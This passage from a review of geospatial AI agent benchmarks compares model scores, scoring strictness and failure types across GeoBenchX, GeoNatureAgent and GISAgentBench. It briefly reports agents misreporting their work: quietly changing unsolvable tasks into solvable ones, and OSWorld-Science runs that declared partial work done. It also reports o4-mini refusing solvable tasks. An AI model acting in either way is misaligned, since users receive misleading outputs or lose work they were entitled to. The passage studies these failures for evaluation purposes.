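The real drop for Claude Sonnet 3.7 is probably larger. If it refused as rarely in the other groups as it did on heatmaps, it solved roughly 80%, 70% and 50% of the solvable tasks in the first three groups and at most 25% in the last. The merging and spatial groups each have only about 30 solvable tasks, so solving a few more or fewer would change these figures noticeably.

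The evidence therefore still supports the claim that scores fall with spatial difficulty, but it comes from two models and a smaller sample than the table suggests. The harder groups also need longer plans, so geometry may not be the cause of the drop.

### Solving tasks and refusing them

The published version of GeoBenchX scores its 123 solvable and 79 unsolvable tasks separately, which removes the problem with the mixed groups. Angelidis and colleagues reproduce the results for eight models. The last column below combines the two scores, weighted by the number of tasks.

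| Model | Solvable tasks matched (%) | Unsolvable tasks refused (%) | All 202 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 17 | 40 |
| o4-mini | 51 | 90 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39 | 40 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 39 | 55 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 62 | 47 |
| Always refusing | 0 | 100 | 39 |

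Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most tasks and refused the fewest, but did only about as well overall as an agent that refuses every task. o4-mini did nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4 on solvable tasks and was far better at refusing unsolvable ones.

The refusal column slightly overstates o4-mini's performance, because it does not penalise refusing a task that has a solution. The model refused 49% of all tasks, which Angelidis and colleagues calculate as about 99 refusals, 71 of them right and 28 wrong. It therefore refused about 23% of the tasks it should have attempted.

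Users may care more about how often a map is right when the agent produces one. o4-mini attempted about 103 tasks and matched the reference on 63 (61%). Claude Sonnet 4 matched it on between 36% and 51% of the tasks it attempted, depending on how many solvable tasks it refused. Claude Sonnet 4 might suit users who can check its maps, since it attempts nearly everything, but o4-mini is the better choice for those who will paste a map straight into a report, because it is less likely to produce a wrong one.

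Angelidis and colleagues found a weak negative correlation (−0.25) between the eight models' task-solving and refusal scores. With so few models, chance could easily produce a correlation this weak, so models that solve more tasks don't necessarily refuse less.

### What went wrong

Krechetova and Kochedykov list seven types of error, only one of which is about geometry. In the geometry errors, models used centroids where they needed whole polygons, requested the centroids of lines, or did not account for centroids that lie outside their shapes. For example, if a user asks which provinces a railway crosses, an agent that replaces each province with its centroid will find almost none, because a line hardly ever passes exactly through a given point.

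Two types of error come from relying on memory. The first is getting a group's members wrong. Models knew the members of long-established international groups but missed recent changes. BRICS had five members until January 2024, when it expanded to include countries such as Egypt and Ethiopia, so a model relying on older text would leave them off the map. Models also had trouble with loosely defined groups, such as the countries of the Upper Nile. The second error is filtering a table by a remembered spelling. An agent that filters a World Bank table for "Egypt" gets no rows because the table spells the name differently. The agent has a function that lists the names in the table, so it could have checked the spelling first.

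Another two mistakes concern data handling. Some models skipped a geographic filter and kept data for a whole continent when the question was about one country, so an agent asked how many kilometres of road Kenya has would report the total for Africa. Others merged a table with every county in the United States when they needed only one state. This is wasteful but harmless if the agent filters the result afterwards, and a grader who looked only at the finished map might not notice it.

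The last two are failures to refuse unsolvable tasks. Models accepted partial data, for example by mapping the one country a dataset covered when the user had asked for several. They also changed the task to make it solvable. An agent asked for a heatmap of wildfires might produce a plausible-looking map of average temperatures instead if the catalogue has no fire data.

The list gives no counts, so it doesn't show which errors lowered scores the most. It fits the scores above, in which failure to refuse lowered several models' scores more than any other weakness.

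### When the steps match but the answer is wrong

Comparing steps can give a low score to an agent that reaches the right answer by a different route, as with the county merge, or a high score to one that follows the right route but gets the answer wrong. Other benchmarks in Angelidis and colleagues' analysis score steps and answers separately, and their results suggest that the second problem is common.

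In ThinkGeo, a benchmark of questions about satellite and aerial images, GPT-4o chose the right tool 68% of the time but correctly answered under 10% of the questions on optical images. In DORA, which uses data from 45 disasters, the researchers told three agents the correct order of tools for each task. This raised the share of tool sequences that exactly matched the reference by 26 to 29 percentage points, but final accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. The most common failure was passing a tool the wrong earlier result, such as the wrong outline of a damaged area.

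The gap is wider in these benchmarks than it would be in GeoBenchX because some of their tools are image-recognition models that make their own mistakes. Even the reference steps in DORA gave the right answer only 80.5% of the time. GeoBenchX's functions calculate exactly, so the main risk there is that the agent calls the right function with the wrong arguments.

Models seem to be weakest at choosing the arguments for their tool calls. In the railway example, an agent that buffers by 1 degree instead of 1,000 metres calls the right function at the right step but gives it the wrong distance. *GeoAgentBench* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with a reference at several levels of strictness. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on accuracy, but no model scored above 45% on whether its arguments were right. In Earth-Bench, another benchmark of satellite data, 13 models found up to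 79% of the right tools but got at most 31% of the arguments right.

In DORA, the best agent also tended to fall further behind the reference steps as tasks needed more tool calls. It was 7 points behind on tasks of two or three calls and 56 points behind on tasks of eleven or more. The gap did not grow perfectly steadily, and longer tasks may also use harder kinds of data, so the number of calls is probably not the whole explanation.

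### GeoNatureAgent's fixed checks

*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, June 2026) tested nine models on 93 tasks without using judges. The agents had 16 tools connected to an online service with three main datasets, covering the suitability of land for absorbing CO₂ in Spain, the probability of gully erosion across Europe, and land cover in Portugal. The benchmark also included seven layers that could be mapped but had no statistics, to catch models that invent numbers.

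The tools automate more steps than GeoBenchX's. One call can return the statistics for a whole province, so the agent never has to choose a CRS or sum raster cells. The agent also has tools for buffers and centroids, but no group of tasks is devoted to them, and the four tasks labelled "spatial reasoning" test knowledge such as which provinces are on the coast. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model picks the right tool and reports the result properly, and involves little geometry.

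The eight checks cover:

- whether the agent called every expected tool
- whether it performed the expected actions on the map
- whether the answer contains the required words
- whether it avoids the forbidden ones
- whether its percentages are within 2 points of the correct values
- whether it drew a chart when one was needed
- whether it stayed within the permitted number of rounds
- what it cost

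An agent passes a task only if it passes every applicable check other than cost. Each model ran the whole set three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which ran it twice.

| Model | Tasks passed (%) | Unsolvable tasks handled correctly (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8 | 50 | $0.127 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.3 | 44 | $0.011 |
| GLM-5 | 50.2 | 44 | $0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0 | 72 | $0.052 |
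| GPT-4o | 41.6 | 44 | $0.070 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.2 | 44 | $0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.1 | 33 | $0.089 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.9 | 39 | $0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.8 | 50 | $0.062 |

Ninety-three tasks are too few to separate the top two models, and DeepSeek V3.2 costs about an eleventh as much. The unsolvable column covers only six tasks, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 13 of 18 runs and GPT-4o in 8.

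The nine models averaged 75% on follow-up questions in a conversation, 72% on questions with a numerical threshold, 65% on Portuguese land cover and 63% on questions in Galician or Basque. They averaged 26% on ranking provinces, 22% on tasks that test the choice of tool, and 13% on comparing two places. The choice-of-tool score is the most reliable of the last three because it comes from 21 tasks, while ranking and comparison had two tasks each.

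### Missing tools or missing credit

Diaz-Ireland and colleagues attribute 68% of the 1,429 failed runs to a missing tool call and under 10% to wrong data, and conclude that models struggle more with choosing tools than with reading results. The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is, because it records only the first check each run fails, and the check for missing tools comes first. A run that skipped a tool and also reported a wrong number counts only as a missing tool call.

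An agent can skip a tool that the reference solution uses and still get the right answer. One task asks the agent to compare how suitable Murcia and Córdoba are for storing CO₂ underground. The reference solution calls a comparison tool once and gets 68.5% and 68.4%, which is effectively a tie. Every model failed, mostly because it never called that tool. But an agent could get the same figures by looking up the two provinces one at a time, and it would still fail the check. The choice of tool matters much more when the task is to rank all of Spain's provinces, because looking them up one by one could use up the ten rounds allowed.

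The Murcia question also seems to misdescribe the data. It refers to geological storage, which means pumping CO₂ into rock, but the layer rates land for absorbing CO₂ under criteria from Spanish environmental rules, so a careful agent could reasonably have refused to answer.

In October, Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, tested whether models fail at comparisons when the two values are close. They used ten new tasks about Portuguese land cover, most of them comparisons. Models did no worse on close values, passing 26% of runs when the values were 0.6 points apart and 22% when they were 45 points apart.

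Limits on rounds and cost mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4 passed none of the comparison runs under strict scoring, but 83% when the researchers excused runs that exceeded those limits. They describe most of the failures as timeouts partway through, but a run that stopped halfway would not have passed the other checks. It seems more likely that Claude reached the right answers but took too many rounds or spent too much. Its average cost on the main tasks was already above the default budget of $0.10.

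### Comparing scores between benchmarks

Both papers on GeoNatureAgent say that its best score, 60.8%, is well below the 85% to 97% reported on general GIS benchmarks. They cite GeoBenchX and GeoJSON Agents for that range, but only the GeoJSON Agents results match it. *GeoJSON Agents* (2025) describes two systems that split the work between several agents. One calls ready-made functions and solved 85.7% of 70 tasks, and the other writes code and solved 97.1%. The researchers checked the logs and outputs by hand. Without the multi-agent setup, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and o4-mini solved 48.6% and 45.7% of the same tasks.

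GeoNatureAgent is not obviously harder than GeoBenchX, where the best score on solvable tasks is 55%. The three models tested on both benchmarks rank in the same order, with similar scores. Claude Sonnet 4 got 55% on GeoBenchX's solvable tasks and 61% on GeoNatureAgent, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 39% and 48%, and GPT-4o got 38% and 42%. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the tasks and scoring are so different.

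Strict scoring explains much of the remaining difference from GeoJSON Agents. The top four models on GeoNatureAgent passed 86% to 90% of the checks. If a task has five checks and a model passes each one 88% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass all five only 53% of the time. The pass rates for checks and for whole tasks are therefore consistent, and which is more useful depends on what a failed check means. A wrong percentage makes an answer useless, but a missing keyword, the reason for 19% of the failures, may only mean that the model used a different word.

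The instructions given to the model also change the scores. When Diaz-Ireland and colleagues switched from an older system prompt to the one used for the main results, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 25.8% to 48.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30.1% to 41.9%, in one run each. Both gains are larger than the gap between any two neighbouring models in the ranking. The software that reads the model's output can matter as much as the prompt. Gemma-3-27B scored 5.7% until the researchers changed their program to read the format in which the model writes tool calls, which roughly tripled its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a similar mismatch, which they did not correct. It passed 85% of the individual checks but only 30.1% of the tasks, half as many as the older Claude Sonnet 4.

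## Tests that check the output file

Users usually care about the file an agent produces, not how it was made, so checking the file avoids most arguments about which tools the agent should have called. GISAgentBench (Pothuri and colleagues, August 2026) takes this approach. Each of its 349 tasks comes with real data, a reference solution and the correct output file. A program that doesn't use a language model compares the agent's file with the correct one. The best of six models got 32.7% of the files right.

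### From a forum question to a scored task

The tasks come from questions on GIS Stack Exchange, a help forum for people who work with maps and spatial data. Pothuri and colleagues filtered the threads by keyword, then had GPT-5-mini reject those about installation, licences, map styling or code syntax, and any too small or vague to have one checkable result. A language model rewrote each remaining thread as a task with the same goal in a new place, so that an agent could not recall a published answer.

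The new places are the San Francisco Bay Area (99 tasks), the Randstad in the Netherlands (91), New York City (51), the Front Range around Denver (40), Houston (40) and South Florida (28). The filter leaves out one-step lookups and map design, so GISAgentBench has nothing like the simple GDP maps in GeoBenchX.

In one GISAgentBench task, the agent has to count the destinations within one mile of each starting point on the Front Range. The prompt defines a mile as 1,609.344 metres, includes destinations exactly on the boundary, and specifies the UTM zone for measuring and the column for the count. GeoBenchX's one-sentence requests leave most of these decisions to the agent. GISAgentBench therefore tests whether an agent can carry out a precise specification, and is a weaker test of whether it would choose a sensible coordinate reference system unprompted.

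Every model had the same 128 functions, about two thirds of which run QGIS operations. Models could make up to 50 calls per task and saw at most 4,000 characters of each result. The reference solutions average 11.7 calls, which leaves plenty for inspecting data or fixing mistakes, but the longest takes 43 and leaves only seven.

Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions. It could examine the data and run its own Python code to work out the right answer, but it had to write the final solution with the same 128 functions. Three GIS experts on the research team then traced the solutions by hand.

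### Two ways to score a file

The strict success rate is the share of tasks where the whole file is correct, so one wrong value fails the task. The scoring program checks the CRS, geometry type, data types and required columns. For a raster, it also checks the dimensions and the value that marks missing data. It then matches rows by their identifiers and compares their values, which must agree to within 0.01%.

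If the correct answer to the Bangladesh railway question were 450,000 people, an agent would pass with any total between 449,955 and 450,045. An agent that double-counted and answered 500,000 would rightly fail. An agent that answered 451,000 because it treated the cells along the edge of the strip slightly differently would also fail, although few users would mind the difference.

The tolerance is so tight that the choice of CRS can determine whether an answer passes. UTM shortens distances along the centre line of each zone by 0.04%, four times the permitted error. An analyst who measured the true ground distance could therefore fail a task whose reference solution used UTM, so it makes sense for the prompts to specify a CRS.

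The closeness score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit. For numbers, it depends on the average percentage difference from the correct values. For shapes, it depends on how many of the correct shapes the agent produced. A polygon counts as correct if the area it shares with the reference polygon is at least half of the area the two cover together. Points and lines must lie within a set distance of the reference ones. An agent that writes no file scores 0.

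An answer can get a high closeness score and still be unsafe to use. The double-counted railway total differs from the correct one by about 10.5% of their average, so it would score about 0.89 on the usual formula.

### Scores by model and type of task

Pothuri and colleagues ran each model once on every task in July 2026.

| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Closeness | Tool calls per task | Calls that returned an error (%) |
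|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7 | 0.66 | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.5 | 0.61 | 15.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5 | 0.60 | 28.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9 | 0.54 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.8 | 0.44 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.3 | 0.38 | 22.1 | 9.5 |

Gemini solved 114 tasks and Claude 103, a gap that could be due to chance. In Pothuri and colleagues' results, the open models averaged a 19% success rate against 28% for the closed ones, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, beat GPT-5.4, a closed one. These figures don't support their description of the three closed models as a clear tier, with the open ones reaching about half their success rate.

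GPT-5.4 used the fewest tokens (about 275,000 per task, compared with 829,000 for DeepSeek) and made only about two more calls than the average reference solution, which left little room to look at the data first. But Claude made almost as few calls and came second, so the number of calls alone doesn't explain the ranking.

The next table averages the six models within each family of tasks.

| Task family | Tasks | Average solved (%) | Best model (%) | Average closeness |
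|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlays and suitability | 93 | 28 | 38.3 (Gemini) | 0.57 |
| Spatial joins and geocoding | 96 | 25 | 38.5 (Gemini) | 0.52 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 45 | 24 | 37.8 (Gemini) | 0.54 |
| Terrain and water flow | 63 | 20 | 28.6 (DeepSeek) | 0.57 |
| Spatial patterns | 52 | 18 | 23.1 (Gemini and Claude) | 0.46 |

Overlay tasks were the easiest on average, and spatial pattern tasks, which include density grids and dividing an area by nearest facility, were the hardest. The ranking of task families differs between models, although Pothuri and colleagues say it is the same for all six. Terrain was Gemini's worst family and DeepSeek's second best. With 52 to 96 tasks in most families and one run each, the order in the middle of the table is not very reliable.

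Terrain tasks have the second-lowest success rate and the highest closeness. Pothuri and colleagues explain that agents often complete these long chains of raster operations but produce results just outside the tolerance. A slope raster can hold millions of cells, and a small difference in how the agent resampled the elevation data changes many of them. Some of these files would probably be good enough for a user who wants to know roughly where the steep ground is.

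Pothuri and colleagues also measured how much of each reference solution an agent carried out. They sorted the 128 functions into about 103 kinds of operation and checked which of the required kinds the agent performed. Agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. Models that performed more of the required operations solved more tasks, with a correlation of at least 0.98 across the six models. For individual runs the correlation was only 0.42, so the measure is much more useful for ranking models than for judging whether a particular file is right.

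The measure is also lenient. It ignores the arguments of each call, so an agent that buffers the wrong layer gets full credit. If a solution needs the same operation on two layers, the agent only has to do it once. A stricter comparison of steps would have given lower coverage and a smaller gap.

### What 91% per step would mean

Reversing the earlier compounding calculation gives the reliability per step that would produce these scores. The simple model assumes that each task has 11.7 independent steps and that each step succeeds with probability p, so the share of tasks solved is p^11.7. For Gemini's 32.7%, p is 0.327^(1/11.7), or about 0.91.

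| Chance of getting each step right (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 83.6 | 12.3 (gpt-oss-120B) |
| 88.5 | 23.8 (average of the six models) |
| 90.9 | 32.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| 95 | 55 |
| 99 | 89 |

In this model, the best agent is about 7 points more reliable per step than the worst, but it solves 2.7 times as many tasks. If the model is right, modest gains in reliability could raise scores a lot.

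The 91% does not measure how often Gemini gets a step right, because real steps are not independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the formula as a baseline and gives a more general version that lets the chance of failure differ at each step. If λ₁ is the chance of failing at step 1, λ₂ the chance of failing at step 2 after getting step 1 right, and so on, the chance of finishing without a failure is (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)… up to the last step. The simple formula is the special case in which every λ is the same. The actual success rate can be higher if agents notice and repair mistakes, or lower if one mistake makes the next more likely.

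Agents can complete long chains of tasks much more often than their success rate on single tasks predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent requests to simulated web services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the single tasks, which predicts about 35% on chains of 20 if each task succeeds independently, but it solved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which mostly checks the last task in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the start of a chain tends to handle the remainder. *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent* (Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Google's agent scored about the same on questions that needed four types of tool as on questions that needed one.

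*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, argues that long runs can go wrong faster than a constant error rate predicts, because agents have limited ability to detect and undo an early mistake. GIS work seems prone to this because so many of its mistakes produce no error message. Only 3.4% of the failed runs that Pothuri and colleagues analysed involved a tool failure that the agent did not recover from. The agent usually found a way round a problem when a function reported it.

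A task's difficulty also depends on more than the length of its reference solution. In one Houston task, the agent has to split canals wherever they cross, find the islands of land they enclose, and mark every canal segment that touches an island. The reference solution takes 12 calls, and all six models solved the task. A task in the Randstad has a reference solution of five calls, and none of the models solved it.

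If every task were equally hard for a given model, and the models succeeded independently of one another, the chance of all six solving the same task would be 0.327 × 0.295 × 0.275 × 0.229 × 0.178 × 0.123, or about 1 in 7,500. We would then expect about 0.05 such tasks among the 349, but Pothuri and colleagues describe three. Some tasks were therefore reliably easy for the models, and the failures were concentrated in the others.

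### How the runs failed

Pothuri and colleagues labelled 1,381 failed runs by the kinds of mistake described in the diagnostic notes. A run could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| A required operation was missing | 28.3 |
| Operations were in the wrong order | 18.4 |
| The agent repeated or undid its own work | 14.4 |
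| Every operation was there, but the output was wrong for no visible reason | 14.1 |
| All the models failed in the same way | 13.8 |
| The agent used the wrong tool | 13.4 |
| The agent never wrote the file | 9.9 |
| An argument or formula was wrong | 7.8 |
| A tool failed and the agent did not recover | 3.4 |
| A CRS conversion was missing or faulty | 2.8 |
| The notes fit none of the labels | 16.8 |

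The five-call task that no model solved was to turn a land-cover raster of the Randstad into polygons on the Dutch national grid. Claude Opus 4.6 converted the raster to polygons in a single call and submitted the result. The raster was in degrees, so the polygons were too, and the file failed the test. The reference solution first converts the raster to the Dutch grid, a step Claude left out.

The most common ordering error was calculating slope from an elevation raster before resampling it. Suppose a ridge has heights of 100, 140 and 100 metres at three points 80 metres apart. GIS software calculates a cell's slope from its neighbours on either side, so the middle cell gets a slope of zero. Splitting that result into 10-metre cells cannot recover the ridge's steep sides. If the agent first interpolates the heights onto a 10-metre grid, most of the cells between the three points get a slope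 of about 50%.

Gemini chose the wrong tool for one task. For each hospital in the San Francisco Bay Area, the agent had to find the land within a kilometre of it that was closer to it than to any other hospital. The reference solution draws the one-kilometre circles and the nearest-hospital areas separately, then intersects them. Gemini replaced those last steps with one function that clips each circle to the polygon around it, and it skipped the repair of invalid shapes. The code ran without errors, but its closeness score was 0. Only Claude solved this task.

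An agent can take a shortcut and still produce a correct file. In the one-mile task, Gemini did so by replacing three steps of the reference solution with a single join by distance. Pothuri and colleagues could count that run as correct because they scored the file. A strict comparison of tool calls might have lowered its score. To choose a shortcut safely, an agent must know exactly what a function returns. For instance, a plain spatial join attaches the attributes of matching features, so an agent that needs the number of parks in each grid cell must also count the matches.

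Pothuri and colleagues don't describe a run that failed purely because of a wrong argument or formula, but several of their tasks make such a mistake easy. In one, the agent has to find ground on the Front Range with a slope of at least 20% (about 11.3°), but the slope function returns degrees. An agent that applied the threshold of 20 directly would keep only ground steeper than about 36%. In another, the agent has to report the length of New York's shoreline in metres, but measures it in a CRS whose unit is the US survey foot.

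Pothuri and colleagues conclude that the failures come mainly from planning the workflow, not from individual calls. This conflicts with the tests in the previous section, where the models were weakest at choosing arguments. Their labels may miss some argument errors. In 14.1% of failed runs, every operation was in a valid order and they found no cause in the sequence of tool names, which would not show wrong arguments. If most of those runs had an argument error, the true share of failures with argument errors would be around 20%.

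The share for missing operations may be too high, as with the missing tool calls that Diaz-Ireland and colleagues counted, because an agent can skip a step in the reference solution and still be right. At least one model did so in 156 of the 349 tasks. Pothuri and colleagues drop such operations when they measure coverage, but only in tasks that some model solved.

### Damaged shapes, mismatched coordinates and missing cells

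The six models together solved 23.8% of all tasks, but the rate varied with the pitfalls that experts had marked in each task. The models solved 15.2% of tasks with geometry errors, 22.0% of those with mismatched coordinate systems, 24.1% of those with missing-data cells, and about 27% of those with mixed units or ambiguous boundaries.

Geometry errors stand out, including polygons whose outlines cross themselves, parcels that overlap their neighbours, and slivers, the thin strips left over when boundaries don't quite match. Most of the data came straight from public sources, but Pothuri and colleagues also damaged some clean parcel layers on purpose by adding slightly enlarged copies of a sample of parcels. An agent that just adds up the areas therefore counts some land twice. This is the same mistake as adding up overlapping railway buffers, except that the overlap is already in the input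 data and the agent has to look for it.

Some damaged shapes do cause an error message. In the shoreline task, Gemini tried to clip the coastline to New York's boroughs, and the function stopped because a shape was invalid. Gemini repaired the shapes and clipped the coastline again, but it still failed the task after 34 calls, with a closeness score of 0.50. The prompt told agents to keep the shoreline's original CRS in the output file, and only DeepSeek did so correctly. Gemini failed because of its CRS mistake, which caused no error message.

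Success on tasks with mismatched coordinates was less than two points below the average for all tasks, which seems small given how easily a CRS mistake spoils a result. One likely reason is that the prompts name the CRS, so models don't have to make the hardest decision, which is choosing it. The labels for failed runs also understate the problem. Only 2.8% of them mention a CRS conversion, but three of the five failures that Pothuri and colleagues describe in detail involve one: land-cover polygons left in degrees, a shoreline saved in the wrong CRS, and a set of points that DeepSeek calculated before converting the polygons instead of after. All three could have been labeled as missing or misordered operations.

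Missing-data cells don't seem to lower success. In a typical task with such cells, the agent has to calculate NDVI, a measure of green vegetation, from an aerial photograph for each address in the Randstad. NDVI is (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red), where each term is the amount of that light the ground reflects. The agent has to leave the value empty if either measurement is missing or their sum is zero. The prompt states this rule, so agents don't have to discover the problem themselves. Three of the six models succeeded.

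These comparisons are only suggestive, because one task can have several pitfalls (the hospital task has three) and pitfalls may be more common in the harder task families. The gap for geometry errors is large enough to take seriously, but the gaps of one to three points for the others could easily come from the mix of tasks.

### Where the answer file may be wrong

Strict scoring works only if the reference file is correct and no other file would be. Claude Fable 5's solutions contained mistakes that automatic checks could not catch. The experts found distances and areas in degrees, slopes calculated from unprojected elevation data, and shapes that the model had measured before repairing them. In some solutions, a formula referred to a column that had never been created, which filled the output with zeros. All of these solutions ran without an error.

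The experts caught these mistakes, but 349 solutions averaging 11.7 calls come to about 4,000 calls to trace by hand. A few mistakes have probably survived, and each would cause correct answers to be marked as failures. Pothuri and colleagues left Fable 5 out of the tests because it had written the answers. They did test Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company. It might have benefited from making similar choices to Fable 5 where a task is ambiguous, but it did not rank first.

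Some tasks appear to have more than one right answer. In DeepSeek's failed task, the agent had to produce one point inside each San Francisco neighbourhood, with coordinates in metres. DeepSeek placed the points before converting the polygons, so its points differed from the reference solution's and received a closeness score of 0. They still fell inside the right polygons, as the prompt required, and either set would have worked for placing labels.

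The steep-slope task has a similar problem. The agent has to calculate slope on a 10-metre grid, but the only elevation raster for the Front Range appears from its name to have a resolution of 81 metres. The result depends on how the agent fills in the heights between the original cells. Copying the nearest value produces flat terraces with cliffs between them, while interpolation produces smooth slopes. The prompt doesn't specify a method, and no model passed. Pothuri and colleagues trace Claude's failure to an unnecessary extra step, but this doesn't explain why the other five models failed.

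They acknowledge the general problem by labeling 13.8% of the failed runs as coming from tasks that all models fail in the same way, which they take as a sign that the task is at fault. If every run on such a task got this label, there would be about 32 of them. Removing these tasks would raise Gemini's score only from 32.7% to about 36%, so flawed tasks of this kind can't explain most of the failures.

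Telling a hard task from a flawed one is also difficult outside GIS. In *APIFlow-Bench*, all 19 models failed the same 18 of the 226 chains, although a reference solution passed each one. The researchers found that the grader checked steps the instructions had not mentioned, but they did not try to determine whether those omissions or the difficulty of the chains caused the failures.

### How strict the scoring should be

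GISAgentBench's tolerance of 0.01% suits work where a file feeds into another calculation, or where a small difference can reveal a conversion error. Other benchmarks allow larger errors. CBGB, a set of questions about satellite data, requires a match to two significant figures, so 45.2 would pass when the correct answer is 45.4. That error is about 44 times the limit in GISAgentBench.

Looser scoring has its own problem, because it rewards plausible guesses. When Slonim and colleagues rescored CBGB with a language model that gave partial credit, systems with geospatial tools gained about 8 points, while those without them gained 31 to 41. The systems without tools were often guessing numbers from memory or web pages. A high closeness score therefore might not distinguish an analysis with a small error from no analysis at all.

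A third option is to list the requirements a correct answer must meet. *GeoFaham* (2026), which describes a system for disaster response, uses a written specification for each task that gives the area, dates, buffer distance, CRS constraints and acceptable numerical error. A language model checks the agent's work against the specification and penalises measurements that did not come from a proper GIS calculation. This method could accept either set of points in the San Francisco task, but it again depends on whether the judge is reliable.

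Across the 349 tasks, the strict rate gives the share of files that a user could accept without checking, provided the user wants exactly what the reference solution produces. Closeness roughly indicates how much of the work the agent did. Gemini's share of useful files is probably above 32.7%, but the published scores don't show how far above, because a closeness of 0.66 could come from many nearly right files or from a mix of perfect and useless ones.

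### One run each, on models already behind the leaders

Running each task only once makes it hard to distinguish what a model can do from what it does reliably. Pothuri and colleagues set the models to pick the most likely output every time, but hosted models can still vary, so Gemini might not solve the same 114 tasks again. In *APIFlow-Bench*, each model attempted every task five times. The models solved 85% to 92% of the tasks at least once, but only 42% to 86% all five times. Someone who can check the results and try again would therefore do better than a one-run score implies, and someone who needs the agent to succeed every time would do worse.

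The scores are also out of date. Pothuri and colleagues ran their tests in July 2026, when newer models were already available. The launch panel for *APIFlow-Bench* that month included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Pothuri and colleagues used Claude Fable 5 to write the answers. They plan to test new models as they come out. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 would very likely beat 32.7%, and based on the compounding calculation, the improvement could be large.

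Results from other tests suggest that output files will still need to be checked for incomplete work. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on six geoscience tasks in scientific software. The failures it lists include two runs by Fable 5.1 and one by GPT-6 Astra in which the agent did part of the work, didn't check how much it had missed, and declared the task done. In GISAgentBench, agents' output files contained on average 83% to 89% of the required rows, depending on the model. A missing row is easy to overlook on a finished map, but under strict scoring a single one is enough to fail the task.

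## Tests that ask models to write geospatial code

The agents in GeoBenchX and GISAgentBench pick from a fixed list of functions and work with data the researchers have already collected. In a code test, the model writes its own program and has to find the dataset, date range and resolution itself.

Two such tests use Google Earth Engine, a cloud service with more than 1,000 datasets, many of them satellite images. A user sends it a short script in Python or JavaScript. Google's servers do the calculation and usually return only a few numbers, so a model that writes the script doesn't process the images itself.

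*The Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark* (CBGB; Cardille, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) has 45 questions on subjects such as deforestation, wildfire damage and urban heat, each with a single number as its answer. Fifteen are easy, 20 intermediate and 10 difficult. Models did better when they could run their code and correct it after an error. The best score was 71%.

*Towards LLM Agents for Earth Observation* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnivEARTH, a set of 140 yes-or-no questions based on articles from NASA's Earth Observatory website. One question is whether Los Angeles had more nitrogen dioxide in its air than San Diego from 2018 to 2019. The model has to support its answer with an Earth Engine script. A later paper with the same title (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 408 questions.

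### Vegetation change between two Julys

One of the newer questions asks whether vegetation in Denmark was browner in July 2018 than in July 2017. A sound script would take these steps.

1. Choose a satellite. A Landsat satellite records cells 30 metres wide but passes over each place only every 16 days. The MODIS instruments on two NASA satellites cover almost every place daily, in cells of 250 metres or more. MODIS suits a whole country, but one of its cells would blur together several small fields.
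2. Select images from 1 July up to 1 August in both years. Earth Engine leaves out the end date, so a window that ends on 31 July loses a day. The months have to match because grain fields turn from green to yellow during the summer even in a normal year.
3. Remove the cells that each image's quality layer marks as cloud or cloud shadow.
4. Calculate NDVI, the measure of green vegetation, for each remaining cell.
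5. Combine each July's images by taking the median value of each cell.
6. Average the cells inside Denmark's border, using only cells that have a value in both years. Otherwise, if clouds hid the west of the country in one year, the script would compare different places.
7. Compare the two averages.

Step 6 also needs a cell size. Denmark covers about 43,000 km², which is about 690,000 cells at 250 metres and 48 million at 30 metres. Earth Engine's default limit is 10 million cells, so the script stops with an error at 30 metres. If the script gives no cell size, Earth Engine can use cells one degree wide after step 5. About six of those cover Denmark, and the script returns an average without an error.

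The invented figures below show what some other mistakes would do.

| What the script compares | NDVI in 2017 | NDVI in 2018 | Its answer for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July with July, clouds removed | 0.70 | 0.50 | Browner (correct) |
| July with July, clouds left in | 0.43 | 0.48 | Greener |
| The clearest image from each summer | 0.55 | 0.64 | Greener |
| July with July, stored values not converted properly | 0.35 | 0.24 | Browner |

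In the second row, clouds cover 40% of the cells in 2017 and 5% in 2018. Clouds reflect red and near-infrared light about equally, so their NDVI is close to zero (0.02 here), which makes the cloudier year look browner.

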